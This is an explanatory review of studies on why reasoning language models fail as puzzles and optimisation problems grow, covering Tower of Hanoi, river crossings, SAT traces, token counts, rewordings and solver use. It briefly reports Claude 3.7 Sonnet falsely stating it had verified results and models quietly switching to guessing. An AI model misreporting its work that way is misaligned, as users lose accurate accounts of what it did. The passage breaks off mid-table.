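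The number of moves didn't predict which puzzles were hard. Claude solved nearly all five-disc Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed on river crossings with three pairs, which take 11, usually going wrong around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river crossings are rare on the web, so the models saw few in training. That is a weak explanation for the three-pair failures, because three pairs with a two-seat boat is the classic version of the puzzle, although the story about actors and agents may have made it harder to recognize.

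Lawsen attributes the difference to how much choice each puzzle involves. Each Hanoi move follows from a rule, while other planning puzzles require choosing between several legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues respond that an 11-move river crossing has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi puzzle. But that comparison matters only if the model searches for the Hanoi solution, which it doesn't have to do if it knows the method.

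### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues included solution pseudocode in the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping to separate finding a method from executing it. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes. They reason that executing a given algorithm should take much less work than discovering one, and conclude that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps.

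The slip explanation predicts the same result for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models probably knew the famous method already and the pseudocode doesn't shorten the list of moves.

Checker jumping is the weaker test of execution of the two puzzles, because its pseudocode was a backtracking search that tries every legal move in turn. With four checkers of each colour, the solution takes 24 moves, but the search may make and undo many others before finding it. Failure on this puzzle therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't follow a procedure that gives each correct move directly.

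With eight discs, Claude typically made its first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. With 12 discs, it went wrong before move 50. A model that solves 95% of 31-move puzzles would complete 255 moves about 66% of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. Claude's accuracy at eight discs was close to zero, so its error rate per move must have been higher on larger puzzles.

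Models may make more errors per move on large Hanoi puzzles because they stop working through each position in their reasoning. Lawsen reports that, according to several readers, they jump straight to the final list of moves. A person who does long division without writing down the remainders makes more errors for the same reason.

Raju and Netrapalli always used ten discs and varied the number of moves by asking for only the first c. Their prompt gave an algorithm that finds the disc for each move directly from the move number in binary. The position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, identifies the disc. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, so the length of the task was enough to cause the decline, with no search and no extra discs.

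That test can't distinguish choosing the wrong move from losing track of the discs. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping and asks it to write the position after every move, which makes it possible to tell the two errors apart.

### Output limits

Lawsen's main objection, published in June 2025, was that the Tower of Hanoi tests measured how much text a model could write. The table shows his calculation, which assumes ten tokens per move. The last column shows the total tokens if a model repeats its whole list of moves each time it adds one.

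| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one final list | Tokens if every step repeats the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 4,960 |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | about 5 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 335 million |

The first version of Lawsen's comment relied on the last column. By that count, a limit of 64,000 tokens would rule out seven discs, close to where accuracy fell, so the models would seem to have run out of tokens. Readers objected that the models don't repeat their lists in this way. After Lawsen corrected the calculation, the limit no longer matched the drop in accuracy, because a single list for eight discs uses only 4% of the available tokens. He now argues that the models stop early, but the message he quotes from a model that broke off its list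 came from someone else's replication, posted on Twitter.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 discs and pointed to the early errors. This is a strong reply to the claim about truncation, because an answer that was only cut short would be correct up to where it stops, and these answers contained an illegal or mistaken move well before the end. It is a weaker reply to the idea that models reason too little before they write the list of moves, since that could also cause early errors.

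Critics also blamed random sampling. Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its estimated probability, so a long list offers many chances for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. R1 did slightly worse, failing completely at eight discs instead of nine. In blocks world, it solved none of the four-block puzzles, compared with 44% under random sampling. Unlucky picks therefore don't explain the collapse, but slips still could, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

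Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the output limit explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached in the previous one. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs, with ten trials at each size. It also used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, just as total reasoning had fallen in the original study.

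This result makes output length an unlikely cause of the collapse, but it doesn't rule out occasional mistakes. The model still had to make 255 correct moves, and one error in any request ruined the attempt. The team also had two copies of the model take turns, but this did worse, with problems starting at four discs. In most trials the copies followed the rules but not the method, moving back and forth between positions without ever finishing.

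### River crossings with no solution

Another of Lawsen's objections was clearly right. The original study used a three-seat boat even for puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution, and gave the models a zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and replied that the main finding stands, because most of their models had already failed at three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle on solvable cases only. At most three pairs can cross with a two-seat boat and five with a three-seat boat, while any number can cross with a four-seat boat. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which take up to 200 moves. It also had little difficulty with two-seat boats. Failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general.

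The puzzle with 100 pairs has a simple solution when the boat seats four. One pair ferries each of the others across in turn, coming back together for the next. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so this is always safe, and it takes 197 crossings. The model only has to repeat two trips and keep count. Its success still shows that a model can sustain a procedure for about 200 moves when each step requires little bookkeeping. The same model failed at 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, where it has to keep track of three changing stacks.

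The hardest river crossings were those with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, with few solutions near the point where the puzzle becomes unsolvable. They also describe larger groups with the same boat as easier, which can't be right because those puzzles have no solution by their own rule. Their measurements do show that accuracy doesn't always fall as puzzles get larger. A puzzle with 100 pairs can be easier than one with five if a larger boat allows a simple method.

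### Programs and shortest plans

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 discs, rather than for the solution itself. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, but he ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The full solution has 32,767 moves, so none of the models could have written it out within the original limit.

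Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They wanted to know whether a model can carry out a long series of steps itself. Lawsen's result makes it unlikely that the models failed on eight discs because they didn't know the method, but it is no evidence that they can carry out the method step by step.

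Lawsen's last objection is that the blocks world prompt he quotes asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding a nearly shortest plan is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that followed the prompt could therefore have worked on a much harder problem than the one it was scored on. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum", but still describes the puzzle's goal as finding the minimum sequence.

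### Nine tasks in April 2026

The models in this dispute date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested newer ones, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all from the second half of 2025. It covers nine tasks, each at five or more levels of complexity, and a program checked every answer. The table gives the results for six of the tasks. In the water jug problem, the model must measure out an exact volume using two jugs of known capacity.

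| Task | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models passed levels 1 and 2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Water jug | All passed levels 1 to 3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | All passed levels 1 to 3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| SAT | All passed levels 1 and 2 | Most failed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro passed up to level 6 |
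| Graph colouring | Strong results at levels 1 to 3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate in the middle levels |
| Sudoku | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro passed level 1 | None passed |

The paper concludes that the Tower of Hanoi scaled furthest overall, while SAT and graph colouring failed earlier. Its explanation is that a model can extend a repetitive template for a long time but loses consistency when many constraints interact. That would fit the idea that NP-complete problems are harder for models than puzzles with a fixed procedure because they require search.

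The individual results support this ranking only weakly. The paper places graph colouring with the Tower of Hanoi among the easier tasks by average pass rate. The levels also aren't comparable across tasks, because the researchers set them by judgement to represent similar increases in difficulty, and the paper doesn't state how many discs or variables each level has.

The researchers also treat an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of heuristic pattern matching, because they assume that genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually. But their own estimate of the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi, which is the slip formula with 2ᴺ − 1 steps, also drops abruptly. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve 86% of five-disc puzzles, 28% of eight-disc puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disc puzzles.

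GPT-5 Pro is the clearest exception to the ranking. It had the highest pass rate overall, about 80%, and passed SAT up to level 6, but it failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. It may have failed because the Tower of Hanoi requires a long answer. The failure may also be due to chance, since the paper appears to record a single outcome for each model at each level, and one wrong move could have caused it.

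## What reasoning traces and token counts show as instances grow

An accuracy score can't show whether a model made one mistake in a long search, stopped searching early, or never searched. A reasoning trace, the saved text of a chain of thought, might show which of these happened if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct. An accurate record of bad reasoning is faithful but not valid. One way to test faithfulness is to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have gone from the prompt to the answer without using the trace, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes as a shortcut.

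*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when nine open-weight models internally settled on an answer. That point often differed from where the answer appeared in the text, most commonly because the model settled early and kept writing. The later text may look like reasoning without affecting the answer.

Shortcuts are less plausible on large instances, because a model has only a fixed number of layers for computation unless it writes out intermediate steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the task.

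Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models on generated arithmetic word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. Models trained on solutions taken from unrelated problems still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, so they can't have depended on the content of what they wrote. At fifteen operations they scored 20%, close to the 15% they would get by always answering zero. A model trained on the right solutions scored 99%, so longer calculations evidently required relevant text.

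But a trace doesn't have to be valid to be useful. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the properly trained model's correct answers followed an invalid trace. Over half of those traces had correct arithmetic and formatting and were invalid only because they used the wrong quantities. Another model, trained on lightly scrambled solutions, was about as accurate as the properly trained one, although none of its traces passed the checks. Puduppully and colleagues point out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

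Other work raises the same doubt about reasoning models. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found cases where reinforcement learning made models more accurate but their traces less valid. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating traces as thinking. An error in a trace is therefore weak evidence about why an answer is wrong, unless the later steps and the answer depend on it.

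### A failed search by DeepSeek-R1

Hazra and colleagues annotated DeepSeek-R1's traces on 3-SAT and compared them with known search methods. R1 used unit propagation, looked for variables that appear only negated or only unnegated, tended to pick variables that appear often, and checked the consequences of a choice before making it. After a contradiction, it often identified the choice responsible and went back to it.

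In one failed trace, R1 wrongly concluded that a formula with ten variables and 30 clauses had no solution. The clauses that matter most are:

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | x3 or not x2 or not x7 |
| 6 | not x6 or not x9 or x3 |
| 10 | not x4 or not x1 or x2 |
| 16 | not x5 or x1 or x6 |
| 18 | not x10 or x5 or x4 |
| 22 | not x6 or x1 or not x4 |
| 27 | not x2 or not x7 or not x3 |

The search went as follows:

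1. R1 set x10 and x9 to false, and x7, x5 and x4 to true.
2. It tried x6 = true and stated that clause 6 required x3 = true. This was a mistake, because x9 = false already satisfied the clause.
3. With x3 true, clause 27 made x2 false. Clause 22 then required x1 to be true and clause 10 required it to be false. R1 noticed the contradiction and went back to its choice of x6.
4. It tried x6 = false. It should have cleared x3 but still treated it as true, and used clause 27 to make x2 false again. Clauses 16 and 10 now conflicted over x1.
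5. It went back further and tried x5 = false. With x4 also false, it stated that clause 18 required x5 = true, and it abandoned the branch. But x10 = false already satisfied clause 18.
6. It considered x10 = true, left part of the search tree unexplored, and concluded that the formula might be unsatisfiable.

The mistakes in steps 2 and 4 did no harm because both contradictions were real. Whenever x7 is true, clauses 3 and 27 together force x2 to be false, whatever the value of x3. The mistake in step 5 was damaging because the branch R1 had just abandoned contained a solution. Setting x7 to true and the other nine variables to false satisfies all 30 clauses.

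Early stopping also contributed to the failure. A slip removed one solution from the search, but the formula has others in which x10 and x7 are both false, and R1 could still have found one by searching the rest of the tree correctly. Its final answer follows from the errors in the trace, which makes it more plausible that they caused the failure. A direct test would be to correct the line about clause 18 and let the model continue from there.

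### GPT-4o's single pass

GPT-4o also called this formula unsatisfiable, but reached that answer differently. It went through the clauses in order and set a variable to satisfy each one that was not yet satisfied. This made x10, x7 and x3 true and x4, x6, x5 and x9 false. Clause 18 then failed. Because the variables in that clause already had values, GPT-4o concluded that no solution existed.

Each of GPT-4o's assignments satisfied the clause it was meant for, but GPT-4o never revised an earlier one, so reaching a contradiction didn't show that the formula was unsatisfiable. Hazra and colleagues describe this as greedy search without backtracking. A single pass like this often works when a formula has many solutions, which fits their finding that GPT-4o did better on such formulas.

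*BeyondBench* describes a similar contrast on a Sudoku grid with 45 blank cells. The ordinary version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, filled 12 cells correctly, then made an error and never backtracked. The reasoning version filled 28 and tried to backtrack, but lost track of the grid in the process. This is only one puzzle, but it suggests that reasoning training can teach a model to try backtracking before it can do so reliably.

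### Wandering through the search tree

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models don't search systematically. By their definition, a systematic search makes only legal moves, reaches a solution, and includes no unnecessary steps. They illustrate the cost of missing branches with a tree in which each solution lies at the end of d two-way choices. If a model keeps the branch leading to a given solution with probability q at each choice, and there are m solutions, its chance of finding at least one is

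p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The table shows this chance for a model that misses 5% of branches (q = 0.95).

| Depth d | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

With ten solutions, the model looks almost perfect up to depth 20 and then declines steeply, although it misses branches at the same rate throughout. A benchmark with only small instances would not reveal the problem.

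With one solution, this is the slip formula with an error rate of 5% and d − 1 steps. The wandering and slip explanations can therefore overlap. A model that follows backtracking search but occasionally overlooks a branch is also wandering by this definition, as R1 was in the trace above.

Some of the errors Lu and colleagues found are harder to describe as isolated slips. In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be solved with 8 × (2 + 13 − 12), one model alternated between the same two failed ideas 90 times until its token budget ran out. Lu and colleagues suggest that models repeat themselves because they keep no explicit list of what they have tried.

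In one study, six reasoning models had to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. As the number of orderings grew, every model, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eventually listed a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner. But the required answer also got longer, so, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a model could fail because it stopped writing, even if it knew a systematic method.

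### Token counts that rise and then fall

Token counts provide evidence about a model's reasoning even when the company hides its traces. A model that searches until it finds a solution or rules out every branch should usually write more on larger instances. If it writes less as instances grow, and its accuracy also falls, it is probably stopping its search early.

Hazra and colleagues found no such drop for R1 on formulas of up to ten variables. Its output grew roughly as a power of the prompt's length. R1 also produced long outputs for very dense formulas, which are easy for a solver. The researchers attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before answering that a formula had no solution. A long trace can therefore contain repeated attempts and still leave parts of the search tree unexplored.

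Yang and colleagues found that R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more as problems became harder, up to a point, and then wrote less. In R1's traces, expressions such as "wait", which often mark a change of mind, followed a similar pattern. Shojaee and colleagues found the same rise and fall in reasoning length on their puzzles. A token limit could keep the counts from rising further, but it wouldn't explain why they fell.

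In Jiang and colleagues' planning benchmark, however, GPT-5.1 and the other leading models wrote more on large instances than on small ones. Token use is also an imperfect measure of search. In Verma's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote about as much on formulas that were easy for a solver as on formulas that were hard for it.

Yang and colleagues also read R1's failed traces and identified four recurring problems:

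- **Guessing after long effort.** On a superstring problem, R1 settled on a string that it acknowledged might lack some required parts. It wrote, "So I'll have to take a guess."
- **Avoiding checks.** On a 40-node vertex cover problem, where every edge must touch a chosen node, R1 considered a test for each edge, called it time-consuming and looked for something easier.
- **Copying the example.** The prompt included a solved example with a different graph. R1 repeatedly listed the 20 nodes in that solution and considered whether similar nodes would work for the new graph.
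- **Repetition.** R1 observed several times that node 8 touched many edges, without getting any closer to a full solution.

The first two problems suggest early stopping. Copying the example is closer to pattern matching, because the nodes in one graph's solution don't help find the solution for a graph with different edges. The examples don't show how common each problem is.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed traces were shorter. The model often outlined a method, left out the detailed calculations, and wrongly stated that it had verified the result. It may have stopped early, or it may have been able to describe the method but not carry it out.

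### From listing tours to rules of thumb

A model can also change its method on a larger instance. In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two of DeepSeek-V3.2's traces on the travelling salesman problem. With four cities, the model listed all three possible round trips, added up their lengths and chose the shortest. With eight cities, it used the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes next to the closest unvisited city. It then looked for improvements by hand and reported the shortest round trip it had found.

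The model's token use rose with the number of cities until shortly before accuracy collapsed, then levelled off or fell. The table shows its results when it worked without code or a solver. A route counted as correct if its length was within 0.1% of the shortest possible.

| Difficulty | Feasible tours | Correct answers | Average excess length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3% | 58.3% | 1.07% |
| Medium | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.14% |
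| Hard | 64.0% | 2.0% | 11.72% |

The share of feasible tours fell by only nine percentage points while correct answers almost disappeared, as one would expect from a switch to a rule of thumb. The switch doesn't explain why more than a quarter of the answers to easy instances were infeasible. Those failures probably came from missing cities or malformed answers.

Chen and colleagues compare the switch to the way experts choose quick approximations when an exact solution would take too long. The comparison is reasonable given the experiment's limit of 16,128 tokens. Seven cities have 360 distinct round trips, and listing them at 40 tokens each would just fit. Eight cities have 2,520, which would take about 100,000 tokens, more than six times the limit.

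DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore used an exact procedure on the small instance and switched to the nearest-neighbour rule on the larger one. That rule can miss the shortest tour even if the model executes it perfectly. In R1's failed SAT trace, by contrast, correct execution of the same search would have found a solution. More tokens would help DeepSeek-V3.2 only if it used them to search exactly, or at least to try more improvements to its tour.

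### From parsing to guessing

In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues measured a change of strategy over many more traces. They gave models an invented grammar, which is a list of replacement rules, and asked whether it could generate a given string. One rule might replace S with A followed by B, and others might replace A with "t43" and B with "t51". Starting from S, these rules generate "t43 t51" but not "t51 t43". The problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so it isn't NP-hard unless P = NP, but a model still has to search through possible ways of splitting the string.

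The benchmark has 200 grammars with up to several hundred rules each, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Petty and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 70.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On the largest grammars, every model scored close to or below 50%.

GPT-5 sorted the traces of three GPT-4.1 models into two groups: those that tried to derive the string or prove that no derivation existed, and those that guessed from surface features. On short strings, the models often used the grammar's rules. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, worked through the possible splits of a five-symbol string and found a full derivation. As strings got longer, the share of traces using the rules peaked early and then fell quickly as the models switched to guessing.

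Some guesses were right for bad reasons. One model correctly rejected a string because it lacked a particular symbol, but that symbol wasn't in the grammar.

Token use also peaked on short strings, at about 10% of the limit, and then declined from roughly the length where models began to abandon the rules. OpenAI hides the full traces of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". A faster valid method is an unlikely explanation for the drop in token use, because accuracy fell so far.

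Their claim that the models could have succeeded with a better strategy is less certain. A textbook parser tests each rule against every way of splitting every part of the string. With 300 such rules, that takes about 86,000 tests for a string of 12 symbols and over 6 million for one of 50. A more efficient parser can skip most of these tests, but parsing the longest strings might still have exceeded the token limit. The models could have worked longer on medium-length strings within that limit.

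Petty and colleagues consider the traces reasonably trustworthy because nothing in the prompt encouraged the models to hide their reasoning. GPT-5 classified the traces by whether they attempted a derivation, not whether every step was correct, so some traces counted as rule-based may contain serious errors. The method can therefore show when models abandon the rules, but not how often they make mistakes in applying them.

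### Which explanation fits which models

The case for a missing procedure is strongest for GPT-4o on SAT, because its trace has no backtracking and its accuracy depends on how many solutions a formula has. But GPT-4o might be able to backtrack if prompted to, so the trace shows only its default behavior.

The explanation for DeepSeek-R1's errors changes with instance size. On ten-variable formulas, its traces show a recognisable search, but it makes slips and leaves branches unexplored. On larger problems, it guesses, avoids checks and uses fewer tokens, which makes early stopping a more important part of the explanation. It also copies from examples, which suggests that it sometimes falls back on pattern matching when the search isn't going well.

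GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both used a sound method on small instances and dropped it on larger ones. This fits the idea that they stopped early better than the idea that they had no procedure at all, although they sometimes replaced the method with pattern matching. *TopoBench* also supports early stopping for DeepSeek-V3.2, which openly gave up on about half of the spatial puzzles. The evidence that o3 makes a similar switch is indirect, because it comes only from token counts and accuracy.

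Smaller models may also stop early. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared failed SAT traces by Llama3-8B with successful ones by Qwen3-14B on the same problems. The failed traces were shorter and more repetitive, and they reached a final answer sooner. Because the traces came from two models, some of these differences could reflect the models' usual writing styles instead of the causes of failure.

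The released models whose traces these studies examined all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer mistakes or search for longer, but outside researchers often can't check this directly because companies commonly release only a summary of the reasoning.

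## Changing the wording or letting the model write code

Experimenters can test how a model works without relying on its reasoning trace. They can change only the wording of a problem instance, or let the model write a program and have a computer do the calculation.

If only the wording changes, a change in accuracy can't come from the size of the instance or how much search it requires. Verma applied this logic to relabelled pigeonhole formulas, but tested only five.

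### The same instance in textbook and everyday words

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, rewrote instances of three NP-hard problems: graph colouring with as few colours as possible, knapsack, and travelling salesman. Their dataset, EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems), gives every instance in textbook form and as three everyday stories. This is a shortened version of one instance in two of its forms:

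| Form | Task |
|---|---|
| Textbook | Nodes 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4 are connected. Colour the nodes so that connected nodes have different colours, using as few colours as possible. |
| Everyday | Students 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4 are friends. Put the students into groups so that no two friends are together, using as few groups as possible. |

In both forms, the best answer puts 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

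Each of the four forms also has an inverted version. In the inverted textbook version of graph colouring, unconnected nodes must have different colours. The team swapped the connected and unconnected pairs in the data, so the best answer stays the same. In inverted travelling salesman, the goal is to find the longest round trip, with long distances turned into short ones. In inverted knapsack, the goal is to find the least valuable set of items that reaches a minimum weight, which is the set left out of the original knapsack.

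The main set has 150 random instances of each problem. Each instance has four to nine nodes or cities, or four to 24 items, depending on the problem. An answer counts as correct only if it is optimal. The table shows results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 answering in text, without solved examples. The everyday figures are averages over the three stories.

| Problem | GPT-4o, textbook | GPT-4o, everyday | GPT-4o, inverted | R1, textbook | R1, everyday | R1, inverted |
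|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 61% | 54% | 1% | 100% | 97% | 38% |
| Knapsack | 48% | 46% | 51% | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| Travelling salesman | 31% | 30% | 17% | 35% | 23% | 28% |

Everyday wording lowered GPT-4o's score by less than seven points on each problem, and with 150 instances, a gap that small could be due to chance. But Duchnowski and colleagues tested three conventional models on the three problems with three kinds of text prompt, and the models scored lower on the everyday versions than on the textbook ones in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The everyday prompts are also longer, which may explain part of the loss.

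Inverting the rule reduced GPT-4o's accuracy far more on graph colouring and travelling salesman, but not on knapsack. Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that conventional models often recite solutions from their training data when they appear to reason. They also found that GPT-4o's accuracy on knapsack fell from 48% to 18% on a second set of instances of similar size, chosen because a simple greedy rule fails on them. This also suggests that GPT-4o lacked a general method.

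### Wording and size together

The team also tested GPT-4o with OPRO, which prompts a model to improve on its earlier attempts over as many as 80 calls. They ran it on two sizes of each problem.

| Problem and size | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 5 nodes | 96% | 95% | 48% |
| Graph colouring, 9 nodes | 56% | 40% | 0% |
| Knapsack, 8 items | 96% | 88% | 96% |
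| Knapsack, 24 items | 24% | 31% | 48% |
| Travelling salesman, 5 cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Travelling salesman, 9 cities | 36% | 5% | 0% |

With five cities, GPT-4o found the shortest trip every time, however the problem was worded. With nine, its accuracy depended heavily on the wording. A model may therefore start failing at a smaller size than tests with textbook prompts show if the same problem is worded differently.

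This result is consistent with pattern matching, but slips could also produce it. If unfamiliar wording makes each step slightly less reliable, the extra errors would reduce accuracy more on longer tasks. Neither explanation accounts for knapsack, where the inverted version was easier at the larger size. Duchnowski and colleagues list several possible reasons but have not isolated one.

### What the reasoning model got wrong

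DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of tokens. The limit was about 10,000 per answer, and 93 of the 100 failed text traces that the team read had reached it. On travelling salesman, in both the textbook and everyday forms, R1 always gave either the shortest trip or no usable answer. The drop from 35% to 23% with everyday wording therefore reflects fewer finished runs rather than worse trips.

On inverted graph colouring, 49% of R1's answers were complete but broke the rule, so running out of tokens can't explain most of its failures. R1 could evidently apply the rule, because it scored between 77% and 87%, with almost no invalid answers, when the same inverted rule was presented in an everyday story. The textbook wording may have led it to default to the usual rule, or the stories may be clearer. The textbook version differs from the original by little more than the word "unconnected", while the stories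 give a reason for the rule, and one states it twice.

The team checked whether GPT-4o had solved the usual problem by mistake. When the prompt included a solved example with reasoning, only 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the usual rule. The figure was 29% for graph colouring alone, so this mistake may explain some of the errors there, but probably not most of them.

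Chen and colleagues found that newer models were less sensitive to wording. They wrote the same instances in three styles, from plain to technical, and measured how predictable each text was to a language model. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 was about the same across the three styles. However, all three travelling salesman prompts were recognisably about visiting cities, whereas one of EHOP's stories is about seating diplomats around a table.

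Adding simple constraints lowered accuracy substantially in Chen and colleagues' tests. One travelling salesman version closed one road and required the trip to use exactly one of two others. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to reliance on familiar versions of the problems. Together with EHOP's results on inverted rules, this suggests that unusual rules lower accuracy more than unusual stories do. The evidence is less direct than it would be from a test that changed only the wording, because a new constraint can change the best answer and give the model more to check.

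### Passing the search to a solver

A model can also translate an instance into an integer program and give that to a solver. An integer program is a list of unknown whole numbers, linear constraints on them, and a quantity to minimise or maximise. For the four-node example above, with up to four colours allowed, the translation works as follows:

1. Each pair of a node and a colour gets an unknown that is 1 if the node has that colour and 0 otherwise.
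2. Each colour gets an unknown that is 1 if any node uses it.
3. For each node, the four colour unknowns must add up to 1.
4. For each connection and each colour, at most one of the two nodes may have that colour, and only if the colour counts as used.
5. The solver minimises the number of colours used.

This gives 20 unknowns and 20 constraints. A graph with nine nodes, 18 connections and up to nine colours needs 90 unknowns and 171 constraints, but the same few loops of code can produce them. The model only has to copy a longer list of connections. The work of translating the problem therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, while the solver handles the search, which can grow exponentially.

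Duchnowski and colleagues asked models to write Python code for Gurobi, a commercial solver. If the code ran, the model received the values of all the unknowns and turned them back into an answer. If the code crashed, the attempt counted as a failure.

| Problem | GPT-4o, textbook | GPT-4o, everyday | GPT-4o, inverted | R1, textbook | R1, everyday | R1, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 56% | 12% | 15% | 91% | 97% | 51% |
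| Knapsack | 89% | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Travelling salesman | 86% | 49% | 75% | 82% | 76% | 71% |

The solver greatly raised accuracy on knapsack and travelling salesman. It did not help GPT-4o with textbook graph colouring, and on the three versions told as everyday stories, GPT-4o did far worse with the solver than when it answered in text. With one story, 99% of its programs failed to run. With the other two, about half of its answers were valid groupings that used too many groups. A solver that finishes returns the best solution to the program it receives, so GPT-4o must have mistranslated the problem or misread the output. Such errors can affect nearly every instance of a story, however small the instance.

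As in text, R1 was weak on inverted textbook graph colouring. Even with the solver, 45% of its answers to these problems were invalid, while it scored at least 95% on the inverted stories. Gurobi did the searching, so mistakes during a long search can't explain these failures. R1 most likely misread the rule or wrote it down incorrectly.

Accuracy declined more slowly with size when models used the solver than with any other method tested, but GPT-4o still solved fewer than 5% of textbook graph colouring instances with 12 and 15 nodes. A solver handles graphs that small very quickly, so the search probably didn't cause the failures. On the smaller textbook graphs, GPT-4o's programs always ran, and it failed by giving invalid or suboptimal colourings. Larger graphs create more chances for such errors because the model must copy more connections and read back more values. A graph with 15 nodes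 and 15 colours has 225 node-colour unknowns.

The team also read 100 of R1's failures with the solver. In 41, R1 kept writing after its answer and broke the required format. Another 32 came from Python errors, most often unclosed parentheses. In 20, R1 copied the instance incorrectly, often by adding or omitting connections. These are slips too, but R1 made them while translating the problem for the solver, not while searching for a solution.

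### Text, Python and solvers compared

OPT-Engine, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests the effect of using a solver separately from the effect of using code in general. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted the same problems in text, with Python but no solver, and with the solver Gurobi. The last problem in the table, minimum-cost network flow, is to ship goods from warehouses to shops as cheaply as possible, and it has a polynomial-time algorithm.

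| Problem | Text, easy | Text, hard | Python, easy | Python, hard | Solver, easy | Solver, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 58% | 2% | 85% | 44% | 92% | 80% |
| Knapsack | 89% | 46% | 88% | 79% | 92% | 96% |
| Network flow | 10% | 0% | 90% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The model's accuracy with the solver hardly fell, and on knapsack it rose slightly. The network flow results again show that a model working in text can fail at problems that aren't NP-hard.

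Python without a solver gave results in between. Chen and colleagues argue that it helps with local calculations but that the model still can't maintain a strategy for the whole problem. But on hard travelling salesman instances, the valid trips from these programs averaged only 0.4% longer than the shortest. Most of the failures were missing or invalid trips, which could also result from a program crashing or running too long.

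Chen and colleagues then tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On small instances it did better in text than with the solver, because its solver programs often failed to run. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on solving optimisation problems. The table shows the share of solver programs that ran.

| Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
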